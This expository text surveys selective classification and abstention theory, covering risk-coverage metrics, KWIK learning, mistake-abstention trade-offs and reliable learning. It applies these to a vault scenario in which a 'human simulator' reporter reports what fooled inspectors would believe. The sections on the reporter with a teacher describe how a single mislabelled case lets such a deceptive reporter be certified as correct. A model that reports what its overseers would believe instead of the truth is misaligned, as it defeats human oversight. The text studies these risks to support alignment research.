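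A coverage requirement suits an owner with a limited number of human reviewers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that automates enough loan decisions for its staff to handle the rest. The same bank could instead limit the error rate and find out how many staff it needs. If the vault's inspectors can check 300 of each day's 1,000 plans, the reporter must answer the other 700. This is dangerous on a day when 500 plans are hard, because the reporter must answer at least 200 of them.

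The three models also differ in what they require of the confidence score. Applying Chow's rule directly requires accurate probabilities. For an error limit or a coverage requirement, the score only has to rank answers correctly from least to most likely to be wrong, and the designer can then use data to find the threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible threshold. To draw one, a tester ranks questions with known answers by the reporter's confidence, then works down the list, calculating the error rate among the answers so far. If a reporter answers ten questions and gets three wrong, its selective risk is 30%.

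| Rank | Confidence | Result | Coverage down to this rank | Selective risk | Errors per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.92 | Right | 50% | 20% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.88 | Right | 60% | 16.7% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.85 | Right | 70% | 14.3% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 0.2 |
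| 9 | 0.66 | Right | 90% | 22.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 0.3 |

An owner who tolerates no errors on this sample can have 30 per cent coverage, with a threshold between 0.95 and 0.97. An owner who accepts a selective risk of 15 per cent can have 70 per cent coverage. Lowering coverage doesn't always lower the selective risk. Going from 70 to 40 per cent coverage raises it from 14.3 to 25 per cent, because the reporter drops three right answers and keeps the confident error at rank 4. Ten questions are far too few to set a real threshold, and even a threshold from a large sample needs a statistical certificate before anyone relies on it.

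### Scoring a whole curve

Researchers who compare many methods usually want a single number, and the most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For a finite sample, this is the average of the selective risk column. Here it is 0.153, and lower is better. Franc and his co-authors interpret it as the expected selective risk when someone picks the required coverage uniformly at random.

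In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. An error at rank 1 counts in every row of the table, and in the first row it makes the selective risk 100 per cent. With ten questions, it adds 0.293 to the AURC, while an error at rank 10 adds 0.01.

They propose averaging the last column instead, which counts errors as a share of all questions asked. The result is the area under the generalized risk coverage curve, or AUGRC, which is 0.11 for this reporter. An error at rank 1 now adds 0.10, and the amount falls by 0.01 with each rank, to 0.01 at rank 10. A reporter that errs at ranks 1 and 10 and another that errs at ranks 5 and 6 both have an AUGRC of 0.11, but their AURCs are 0.303 and 0.149.

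For large samples, AUGRC separates into two parts. Let a be the share of right answers at full coverage, and let u be the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

AUGRC = (1 − u) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)².

A reporter with a = 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.05 if its confidence is random (u = 0.5) and 0.005 if its ranking is perfect (u = 1). Improving either accuracy or ranking with the other fixed always improves AUGRC. AURC lacks this property. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Traub and colleagues found that one method had a better AURC than another with higher accuracy and better ranking. The more accurate method made 446 errors, but a handful of very confident ones accounted for most of the harm to its AURC. Many of the photographs that led to such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Across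 six datasets and 13 methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

The criticism is sound for comparing methods in general. But an owner will run the reporter at one threshold, and both areas average over coverages the owner will never use. An owner who plans to answer only 30 per cent of questions should care a great deal about an error at rank 1. Traub and colleagues accept this distinction and recommend selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold. They also suggest computing AUGRC over part of the range if some coverages are irrelevant.

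The finding about labels is particularly troubling in the vault case. If a hacked camera fools the people labelling the test, a direct translator that confidently answers "no" is marked wrong near the top of its ranking, where errors raise AURC most.

### Why real curves fall short

A reporter's ideal curve shows the accuracy it would have if it gave all its right answers before any wrong ones. If a share a of its answers are right, the ideal accuracy is 100 per cent up to a coverage of a, and then a divided by the coverage. The reporter in the table has a = 0.7. At 80 per cent coverage, its ideal accuracy is 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5 per cent and its actual accuracy is 75 per cent, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points. At 40 per cent coverage, the gap is 25 points.

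Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Noise: the answer is partly unpredictable from the input, or labellers disagree about it.
- Model limits: the model is too simple to represent the best rule.
- Ranking error: the accuracy lost because the confidence score selects the wrong questions to answer.
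- Limited data: the tester estimates the curve from n cases, which adds an error proportional to 1/√n. Halving it takes four times as many cases.
- Imperfect training, and differences between the training and test cases.

The sum is an upper bound, so its terms don't divide the gap into exact shares, and one change can affect several terms. For instance, a larger model often gets more answers right and ranks them better. The terms are still useful for deciding what to fix. Extra labels for each case help with noise, but they don't help a reporter whose confidence ranks its answers in the wrong order.

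Rabanser and Papernot also tested Google's Gemma 3 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The area of the gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so some questions in the noisiest quarter may have had clear answers that the models found difficult.

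Recalibrating the confidence score, a popular remedy, does little to reduce the gap. Suppose a developer finds that answers with 0.99 confidence are right 90 per cent of the time and those with 0.95 confidence are right 80 per cent of the time, and corrects the scores accordingly. The order stays the same, so at any coverage the reporter answers the same questions and makes the same errors. The risk-coverage curve therefore doesn't change, though the correction matters for Chow's rule, which uses a fixed probability as its threshold. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, can reorder questions slightly when there are many possible answers, but not when the only answers are "yes" and "no". In Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks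 reduced the gap most.

An accurate model can still perform poorly when allowed to abstain if its confidence score ranks its answers badly. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) describes an accurate image classifier whose selective risk never fell below 5 per cent, however few images it answered. Replacing its confidence score with another computed from the same outputs, without retraining the model, reduced the risk to 2 per cent at 55.3 per cent coverage.

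Rabanser and Papernot suggest testing for this kind of fault by training a second model to predict, from the first model's internal features, which of its answers are wrong. If the second model predicts the errors better than the first model's confidence does, the ranking can be improved. On CIFAR-100, the test found considerable room for improvement in ordinary networks and very little in the averaged ones. The test needs correct labels, so for a reporter it can only find errors that the labellers can recognise.

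### Trained selection heads against a simple threshold

The simplest confidence score comes from the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The reporter uses the largest of these numbers as its confidence and abstains when it is below a threshold. This rule works with any trained classifier and requires almost no extra computation.

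In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue that a network should learn when to abstain while it learns to answer. They compare two students preparing for an exam that has one question on each of ten topics, where each student must answer five questions. Alice studies the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten, so Alice should get the better mark.

SelectiveNet has three heads on a shared network. The prediction head gives the answer, and the selection head gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to release it. The auxiliary head learns to answer every question, and the designers discard it after training. Without it, the network would concentrate on part of the training data before it had learned useful features, and might settle on the wrong part. For a target coverage k, training minimises

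½ · [selective risk + 32 · max(0, k − coverage)²] + ½ · (auxiliary head's average loss).

The squared term penalises the network for answering too few questions. The trained network still missed its targets on new images, reaching 80 per cent coverage when the target was 75. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by resetting the threshold on a separate set of unlabelled images.

On CIFAR-10 at 80 per cent coverage, SelectiveNet misclassified 0.86 per cent of the images it answered, compared with 1.05 per cent for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. Each answered about 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, so SelectiveNet made about 69 errors instead of 84. The improvement was consistent across coverage levels, but SelectiveNet had to be trained separately for each one.

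Later work explained the improvement differently. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), Feng and colleagues trained networks with selection heads or an extra "abstain" output, then ignored these and applied a threshold to the same network's softmax score. This worked better than using the selection heads or the abstain output. They concluded that the gain came from the special training, which had produced a better classifier, and not from the selection mechanism.

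Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. Applying a threshold to the average softmax score of ten trained networks ranked first at every coverage level, but at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it at each level. A softmax threshold on a single network came second on average error. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best methods in at least one comparison. Traub and colleagues likewise found that none of the other methods they tested consistently beat a plain softmax score.

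Trained selection heads therefore do not reliably beat a simple threshold, though *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports better selective prediction when the softmax score guides the selection head during training. For now, a developer should start with a softmax threshold, average several reporters if resources allow, and keep a selection head only if it beats both on held-out cases.

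This advice comes mostly from images and tables. The evidence for language models is thinner, though Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in the smaller Gemma model, where averaging five fine-tuned copies improved the ranking and temperature scaling did not reduce the gap. A selection head on a reporter could also use the predictor's internal state, which may contain signs of tampering that the softmax score does not reflect. But access to internal features does not guarantee success. ConfidNet, which uses a classifier's internal features to estimate whether its answer is right, was also significantly worse than the best methods in at least one of Pugnana and colleagues' comparisons. And the easy set contains no well-hidden thefts, so a head trained only on it gets no examples of the errors that matter most to the vault's owner.

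## Learning when every abstention is answered by a teacher

A reporter trained only on the easy set learns nothing from the questions on which it abstains, because nobody gives it the answers. KWIK learning is the theory of the setting in which a teacher supplies the true answer after every abstention. Each "I don't know" then yields a training example, so the reporter should need to abstain less often over time.

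### The protocol

Li and colleagues define KWIK learning as a game between a learner and an environment that may be adversarial. Both know the hypothesis class H, the permitted error ε and the permitted failure probability δ.

1. The environment picks the true rule from H and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment picks a question x, which may be the most awkward one available given everything that has happened so far.
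3. The learner gives an answer or abstains.
4. An answer must lie within ε of the true answer y. A single answer outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
5. If the learner abstains, it sees a label. In the simplest case this is y itself. In noisy versions it is y plus a random error or, when y is a probability, a 1 or a 0 drawn with that probability.
6. The game returns to step 2.

The chance of a failed run must be at most δ. For yes-or-no questions, coded as 1 and 0, any ε below 1 means the answer must be exactly right. The learner gets no feedback when it answers.

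The KWIK bound, written B(ε, δ), is the largest number of times the learner can abstain, however long the run lasts. Ideally it grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class, such as the number of variables in a rule.

A reporter that always abstains cannot meet any such bound. If the bound is 1,000, the same question can come up 1,001 times, and the reporter exceeds the bound on the last one. A learner that has used up its 1,000 abstentions must answer every later question correctly. The bound therefore serves the same purpose as a coverage floor, without requiring a specified distribution of questions.

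### Memorising and enumerating

A finite KWIK bound can still be too large to be useful. The memorising algorithm is a lookup table that adds an entry after every abstention. It works for any rule if the labels are free of noise, and its KWIK bound is the number of possible questions. For a vault with 500 on/off actuators, that number is 2^500, so nobody would ever see the difference between this program and one that always abstains. Requiring a polynomial bound excludes the memorising algorithm.

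The enumeration algorithm keeps a version space, which starts as the whole hypothesis class H, and applies every remaining rule to each new question. If the rules all agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it abstains, receives the label and deletes every rule that was wrong. It never deletes the true rule, so a unanimous answer is always right. Each abstention leads it to delete at least one rule, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules in the class.

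In the bar example with 20 patrons, memorising may take 2^20 abstentions, or about a million. Enumeration takes at most 379 abstentions, because there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. This bound is pessimistic, since one label often deletes many rules. With five patrons and 20 rules, the first abstention always deletes at least four.

The main drawback is computational. Storing the version space rule by rule can take an exponential amount of memory (Balsubramani, 2015, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*). Some classes have enough structure to avoid this, and linear rules are the most useful example.

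### Numerical answers

Some questions have a probability as their answer, such as how often a floor sensor gives a false alarm. Li and colleagues treat this as estimating the bias of a coin. The learner abstains on the first T trials, records whether each gave a 1 or a 0, and from then on answers with the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is enough to take

T = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives 738 abstentions, the same number as for estimating coverage. Tightening ε to 0.01 raises it to 18,445. If the teacher could reveal the probability itself, one abstention would be enough, so the rest are needed only because the teacher's answers are noisy.

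In linear regression, the answer is a weighted sum of d known quantities, with weights unknown to the learner. Without noise, the KWIK bound is d. The learner checks whether the new list of quantities is a linear combination of lists it has already seen. If it is, the same combination of the old answers gives the new one exactly. If not, the learner abstains. This can happen at most d times, because every possible list is then a combination of those already seen.

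Noise again makes the problem much harder. The learner fits the weights by least squares and abstains when it has too few past examples close to the new question, or when those examples are poorly suited to the fit. The bound on abstentions rises to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of quantities, d, multiplies the bound by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by sixteen. The bound is this large partly because the hostile environment can react to the learner. Balsubramani cites a bound of order d/ε² for an environment that fixes its questions in advance. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first bound is 10 billion abstentions and the second is 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

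### Why the framework was built for exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and its own choices determine what data it collects. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a finish along one of three paths. The cost of each stretch of path is a weighted sum of three known features. The true weights, unknown to the agent, are 1, 2 and 0, so the top path costs 12, the middle path 13 and the bottom path 14.

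The agent tries the middle path first. It finds that stretches with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and that a stretch with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. An ordinary regression may give the weights 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations. The estimated path costs are then 14, 13 and 14, so the agent takes the middle path forever. It never corrects the mistake because it sees only the costs of the stretches it crosses.

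A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine, even if the weights remain uncertain. The bottom path has a stretch with features (0, 1, 1), which equals (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0), so that stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 and the path must cost 14. The top path has stretches with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of past observations produces, so the learner abstains. The agent assumes for the time being that those stretches cost nothing, so it takes the top path on its second journey and finds that the assumption was correct. With d features, such an agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times.

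Rmax, an earlier exploration algorithm, relies on the same division. It marks each transition between situations as known once it has enough data to estimate its probability accurately, and it steers the agent towards the unknown ones. Li and colleagues identified two requirements that such algorithms share. The answers must be accurate because the agent acts on them, and the abstentions must be few because each one can send the agent on a wasted trip.

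In this setting the environment serves as the teacher, since the agent gets its label by acting and observing the result. The vault's owner cannot test an unknown plan this way, because the diamond might be lost for good. When errors are irreversible, an agent that abstains has to ask for help instead.

### Classes that are easy to learn but costly to know

Any KWIK learner can be converted into one that always answers by replacing each abstention with a guess, and the number of mistakes it makes never exceeds its original KWIK bound. Converting a learner that always answers into a KWIK learner can fail badly.

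Suppose a panel has ten on/off switches, and exactly one of the 1,024 settings opens a hatch. A learner that may guess can answer "closed" until it is wrong, and that mistake reveals the setting, so it errs only once. A KWIK learner must abstain whenever it can't tell whether a setting opens the hatch. Each "closed" label rules out only one setting, so if the environment leaves the right one until last, the learner abstains 1,023 times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses this class of rules, with 2^n − 1 abstentions for n switches, to show how restrictive the ban on mistakes is.

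More natural rules have the same problem. A conjunction is a rule such as "the hatch opens if switches 2, 5 and 9 are all on." Li and colleagues note that a guessing learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes when learning a conjunction of n variables, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 500 switches, the guessing learner makes at most 501 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need about 10^75 abstentions.

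For some very simple rules, there is no finite bound on abstentions. Suppose the diamond is in place whenever the reading on a scale, which can be any real number, exceeds an unknown threshold. However many labels the learner has, a gap remains between the highest reading known to mean "gone" and the lowest known to mean "present", and the environment can always pick a reading inside that gap. Allowing any fixed number of mistakes does not help with an infinite set of thresholds, as Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) observe in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. Restricting the threshold to 1,024 possible positions restores the enumeration bound of 1,023.

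### Trading mistakes for abstentions

Sayedi and colleagues asked how much less often a learner must abstain if it is allowed a few mistakes. The learner could start with any class of 1,024 rules, one of which is right.

If the learner may make no mistakes, enumeration needs at most 1,023 abstentions, and for thresholds no method can guarantee fewer.

A learner allowed one mistake can take a vote among the remaining rules. It answers with the majority when fewer than 32 rules (the square root of 1,024) are in the minority, and abstains otherwise. Before the first mistake, every abstention deletes at least 32 rules, so the learner abstains at most 32 times. If the majority turns out to be wrong, fewer than 32 rules remain, and enumeration needs at most 30 more abstentions. The total stays below 64. Recalculating the cut-off after every question lowers the bound to about √(2 × 1,024), or 45.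 The same arithmetic appears in the well-known puzzle of using two eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

If the learner is allowed ten mistakes, it never needs to abstain. It always predicts what the majority of the remaining rules predict, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them, and ten mistakes reduce 1,024 rules to one.

For k permitted mistakes, the general bound is (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. As k increases, the bound falls steeply at first and then levels off, so allowing one or two mistakes gives nearly all the benefit.

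Allowing mistakes in order to reduce abstentions requires more feedback. Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner sees the true answer after every question, including those it answers. In KWIK learning the teacher replies only to abstentions, which is enough because confirming a unanimous, correct answer would teach the learner nothing. But a learner that can make mistakes has to be told about them, or it will repeat the same mistake whenever the question comes up. An owner who accepts one mistake to save nearly 1,000 abstentions must therefore be able to check every answer, or at least find out about every wrong one.

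Sayedi and colleagues also give fast algorithms for particular classes, and one of them fits the vault rather well. Suppose a plan is bad whenever it uses at least one of an unknown set of harmful actuators. The learner sorts the 500 actuators into known harmful, known harmless and undecided, and responds as follows:

- If the plan uses a known harmful actuator, the learner answers "bad".
- If it uses only known harmless ones, the learner answers "safe".
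- If exactly one actuator in the plan is undecided and the others are harmless, the learner abstains, and the label settles that actuator.
- If two or more are undecided and none is known to be harmful, the learner answers "bad". If that is wrong, all the undecided actuators in the plan must be harmless.

If the learner makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 500 − 2M times, and M is at most 250. A learner that must never make a mistake needs exponentially many abstentions on this class. All of the first learner's mistakes are false alarms, so it is a conservative reporter that never passes a bad plan as safe. It also depends less on feedback. If the owner discards rejected plans without checking them, nobody finds the false alarms, and the reporter keeps rejecting some good plans but remains safe.

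### The extended Littlestone dimension

The bounds above depend on how many rules a class contains, but two classes of the same size can need very different numbers of abstentions. With one permitted mistake, the 1,024 possible hatch settings need no abstentions, while 1,024 thresholds need dozens. Zhang and Chaudhuri found a measure that gives the exact number for each class.

It builds on Littlestone's dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make when it must answer every question. The adversary uses a tree of questions, each with a YES branch and a NO branch, in which every path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. Whatever the learner answers, the adversary declares the opposite correct and follows that branch. If every path contains ten questions, the learner makes ten mistakes. The dimension is the largest number of questions that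 such a tree can have on every path.

In the extended version, each question in the tree also has a fixed reply for the adversary to use if the learner abstains. The extended dimension ELdim(H, k) is the largest number of rounds, counting both mistakes and abstentions, that an adversary can force from every learner that guarantees at most k mistakes. For a finite class it can be calculated recursively. Let H(x, y) be the rules in H that give answer y to question x, and let y′ be the opposite answer. The dimension is 0 if only one rule is left. Otherwise, taking the maximum over every question on which the rules disagree and both values of y,

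- ELdim(H, 0) = 1 + max ELdim(H(x, y), 0);
- ELdim(H, k) = 1 + max min[ELdim(H(x, y), k − 1), ELdim(H(x, y′), k)] for k of 1 or more.

The minimum in the second line represents the learner's choice between answering y′, which risks using up one of its allowed mistakes, and abstaining, which lets the adversary reveal y′. The optimal learner calculates the worst outcome of answering YES, answering NO and abstaining, then picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which gives it the best worst case a deterministic learner can achieve.

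For any finite class, Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the dimension is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. Thresholds reach this limit exactly. With 1,024 rules and one permitted mistake, t = 44 fits because 1 + 44 + 946 = 991, while t = 45 gives 1,036 and does not.

| Mistakes permitted | Abstentions, by the voting methods of Sayedi and colleagues | Mistakes and abstentions together, best learner on 1,024 thresholds |
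|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64, or about 45 with a moving cut-off | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The dimension also applies to infinite classes, where it can change abruptly with the number of mistakes allowed. Suppose the answer is YES on all but at most three of infinitely many questions. A learner allowed three mistakes can always answer YES and will make at most three. A learner allowed only two may have to abstain an unlimited number of times, because once it has made both, any new question might be the third exception.

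The optimal learner still needs a true answer after every round. It must also compare the dimensions of many subsets of the class, which is rarely practical when the class is large.

### When no rule in the class is right

All these guarantees assume that the class contains the true rule. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even if the class does not contain the rule, although the answers may then be wrong. This limit prevents the learner from always abstaining, but it also leads a learner with the wrong class to give answers it has no basis for.

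With yes-or-no questions, an enumeration learner gets no warning of this. Whenever it abstains, some of its rules predict YES and others NO, so some rules fit whichever label the teacher gives, and the version space never becomes empty. Eventually the remaining rules agree on every question that arrives, so the learner stops abstaining and receives no more labels that could expose the error. If fights at the bar also depend on the football results, the owner may settle on an innocent patron as the instigator and remain certain of it. A developer can guard against this by having someone check a random sample of the answers, but the KWIK protocol does not include such checks. Questions with more than two possible answers are somewhat safer, since a label may contradict every remaining rule and reveal that the class is wrong.

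Another precaution is to allow for several classes. Li and colleagues show how to run one learner for each class and abstain whenever any learner abstains or two disagree. Suppose one learner assumes that the answer is the distance from an unknown point on a line, and another that it is a straight-line function. After seeing that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4, the first places the point at 4, and the second calculates a slope of 1/3. For the input 1, their answers are 3 and 5/3. The combined learner therefore abstains, receives the label 3, and drops the straight-line learner. With noise-free labels, the combined bound on abstentions is the sum of the separate bounds plus one less than the number of learners. This weakens the assumption with a modest increase in the bound, but one of the classes must still be right.

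Zhang and Chaudhuri instead allow the truth to differ from the best rule on at most l questions. For some classes, even one with a single rule, a learner that may make fewer than l mistakes can face an unlimited number of abstentions, and randomising its answers does not help. If a finite class is wrong on at most l questions and the learner may make k mistakes, where k is at least l, the mistakes and abstentions together number at most

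e · (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For 1,024 rules and three exceptions, this gives about 11,100 rounds with three permitted mistakes, 435 with four and 71 with ten. A developer who suspects a few exceptions should therefore permit slightly more mistakes than the number of exceptions they expect.

Agnostic KWIK learning deals with errors that are spread over many questions. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, let the best rule in the class be an imperfect approximation to the truth. They prove that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning, the framework's original use. But learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even for simple problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*,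 point out that for linear rules the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each extra dimension doubled the number of labels, 20 extra dimensions would multiply it by about a million.

### Detecting ambiguous training data

Taylor and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up KWIK learning while working on a problem they call inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is to train a system that detects when its training data badly underdetermine how to classify a new case, and asks a person only then.

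Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and researchers found that it had learned to recognise brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on a cloudy day, and would request a label from the teacher.

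Suppose a KWIK learner's hypothesis class contains both "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness". The two rules agree on every training photograph, so the learner keeps both. They disagree on the first bright photograph of an American tank, so the learner abstains. A person then labels the photograph, and the learner discards the brightness rule.

KWIK learning appealed to Taylor and colleagues partly because its guarantee is strong. They wanted systems that make no significant mistakes after a certain period, since one mistake could be catastrophic, and they thought being right 95 per cent of the time was not enough. They also wanted to avoid assuming that future cases resemble the training data. For example, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned of the classifier. KWIK learning allows the questions to change in response to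 the learner in this way.

They acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules in few dimensions, and that the realizability assumption was strong. They thought an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its rules could capture and flag the affected predictions, perhaps by abstaining. This conflicts with a fixed limit on abstentions, because a learner whose rules are all inadequate may have to flag cases indefinitely. They left open what guarantees are possible for rules as complex as neural networks.

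Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* also questions whether asking for labels is the right approach at all. A tank classifier that had learned to respond to brightness might query the user about blank images of intermediate brightness. The puzzled user would label them all "not a tank", and the classifier would learn exactly how bright a picture had to be to count as a tank. Its queries would refine the boundary of the wrong concept without revealing that a different concept was possible. The page suggests that a good method should detect when more than one plausible concept fits the data.

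KWIK learning only partly meets this objection. It will find the disagreement between tanks and brightness if both rules are in the class and a photograph arrives on which they differ. But it treats all disagreements alike. If the class contains 1,024 possible brightness thresholds, the learner may abstain hundreds of times over differences between them that no user cares about, before or after it asks the one question that matters. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on by predicting how a person would respond to the two interpretations, so the real difficulty was getting it to ask. The reply was that a developer who uses induction to teach a system what a user is, or wants, cannot rely on the system already understanding this.

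MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Jessica Taylor, describes an attempt to replace realizability with a weaker assumption. The system starts with a prior Q, which assigns a probability to each possible rule, while the correct prior P is unknown. The "grain of truth" assumption is that Q gives every rule at least some fixed fraction, say a thousandth, of the probability that P gives it. Over any run of questions, Q therefore gives the actual labels at least a thousandth of the probability that P does. A single question on which P was certain of the right answer and Q gave it one chance in a thousand would reach that limit, so such serious errors must be rare. Taylor described the early results as promising for some problems but incomplete. The assumption is also hard to check without knowing P.

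### A reporter with a teacher

For a reporter, each question x consists of the predictor's internal state and the query, and each rule in the class is a way of reading an answer from that state. The guarantee requires the class to contain the direct translator.

If the class also contains the human simulator, both rules fit every label in the easy set. They disagree at the first well-hidden theft, so the learner abstains, as the owner wants. If an inspector then opens the vault and reports that the diamond is gone, the learner eliminates the human simulator for good. If the teacher only watches the footage and replies that the diamond is there, the learner eliminates the direct translator, and enumeration never readmits a rule. One wrong label is therefore enough to turn the reporter into a human simulator whose answers the algorithm still certifies as correct. Algorithms for noisy labels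 don't solve this, because they average out random errors, and the errors from a hacked camera always go in the same direction. The teacher must have some independent way to learn the truth, and for the hardest questions there may not be one.

Where such a teacher does exist, the KWIK bound limits the total workload. With 1,024 rules and inspections that take an hour each, the worst case over the reporter's lifetime is 1,023 hours, or about 26 working weeks of 40 hours. Because this total is fixed, the guaranteed coverage rises with use. At 1,000 questions a day, the reporter might abstain on everything on the first day, but its overall coverage must be at least 89.8 per cent after ten days and 99 per cent after a hundred. The abstentions can occur at any time. If the vault's search begins to produce a new kind of plan after two years without abstentions, the reporter may need an inspector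 again, so the owner cannot dismiss the inspectors once the abstentions seem to have stopped.

A class of 1,024 rules is tiny, since ten bits can specify any one of them. With 100 bits per rule, there are 2^100 rules, and enumeration could require about 10^30 inspections. For that larger class, the bound of Sayedi and colleagues falls to 10,240 abstentions with 9 permitted mistakes, 400 with 24, and 200 with 49. This bound assumes that someone also reveals the truth about every question the reporter answers, so the teacher checks everything and the reporter saves no inspections while it is learning.

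Linear rules look more manageable at first. If the answer were a noise-free weighted sum of 4,096 internal values, 4,096 labels would be enough. But a reporter has to answer yes or no, which means comparing the sum with a threshold, and without a further assumption that class has no finite bound. Sayedi and colleagues assume a margin γ, meaning that no question falls too close to the dividing line. With k permitted mistakes, the number of abstentions is then of the order of

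R^(1/k) · log R, where R = (1 + √d/γ)^d.

For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, allowing ten mistakes lowers the bound to roughly 1,100, up to a constant factor. Balsubramani notes that the number of allowed mistakes must grow in proportion to d to keep the bound manageable. With 4,096 internal values and the same margin, the bound is still around 17 million even if 4,096 mistakes are allowed. These are worst-case figures, and a real sequence of questions might need far fewer labels, but a developer who relied on that would no longer have the KWIK guarantee.

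A developer can also make the bound look excellent by choosing a very small class. If the class contains only the human simulator, enumeration never abstains. The proof that every answer is correct is still valid, but it assumes that the class contains the direct translator, which is false here. A specification that cites a KWIK bound should therefore name the class, give evidence that it contains the direct translator, and state how many abstentions the owner's inspectors can handle.

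## Learning from a fixed set of labelled cases without ever being wrong

KWIK learning needs a teacher who remains available to supply answers. A developer with a fixed set of labelled cases gets no further answers after training, so the reporter must work out from those cases alone which questions it can answer safely. To offset this restriction, the theory usually assumes that the training cases and later questions are random draws from the same distribution, which removes the adversary that made many of the KWIK bounds so large.

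### Reliable and useful learning

Rivest and Sloan call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". To rule out programs that always abstain, they also require the algorithm to be useful, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstains on at most a fraction ε of cases, whatever distribution the cases come from.

Their learner keeps a version space and answers when all the candidate rules in it agree. For a complicated concept, there would be too many candidates to store, so a teacher splits the concept into small steps and teaches one per lesson. In the tax example, one lesson covers "my child or my parent", another covers "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine the results. During each lesson, the learner skips any example on which the candidates for an earlier step disagree. If the finished program abstains,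 the learner can tell which step caused the doubt and ask the teacher for more help with it.

Reliability takes far more examples than ordinary learning. An ordinary learner outputs a single rule with an error rate of at most ε, and with K candidates it needs about

(1/ε) · (ln K + ln(1/δ))

examples. For 1,024 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 993. A reliable learner needs all its surviving candidates to agree on 99 per cent of cases. Rivest and Sloan ensure this by making each candidate K times as accurate, which by the same formula takes about a million examples for a single step.

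Some concepts require far more examples. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no reliable and useful learner can learn rules such as "the hatch opens if switches 2, 5 and 9 are all on" from a polynomial number of examples. Suppose a panel has 20 switches, the hatch opens only when all 20 are on, and every example is a random setting with exactly ten on, so every label is "closed". For a new setting with ten on, the rule "the hatch opens if these ten switches are on" fits all the labels, because no other setting has the same ten on, but it predicts "open" for the new setting. The learner must therefore abstain on every such setting it has not seen. There are 184,756 settings with exactly ten of the 20 switches on, and about 10^149 with exactly 250 of 500 on.

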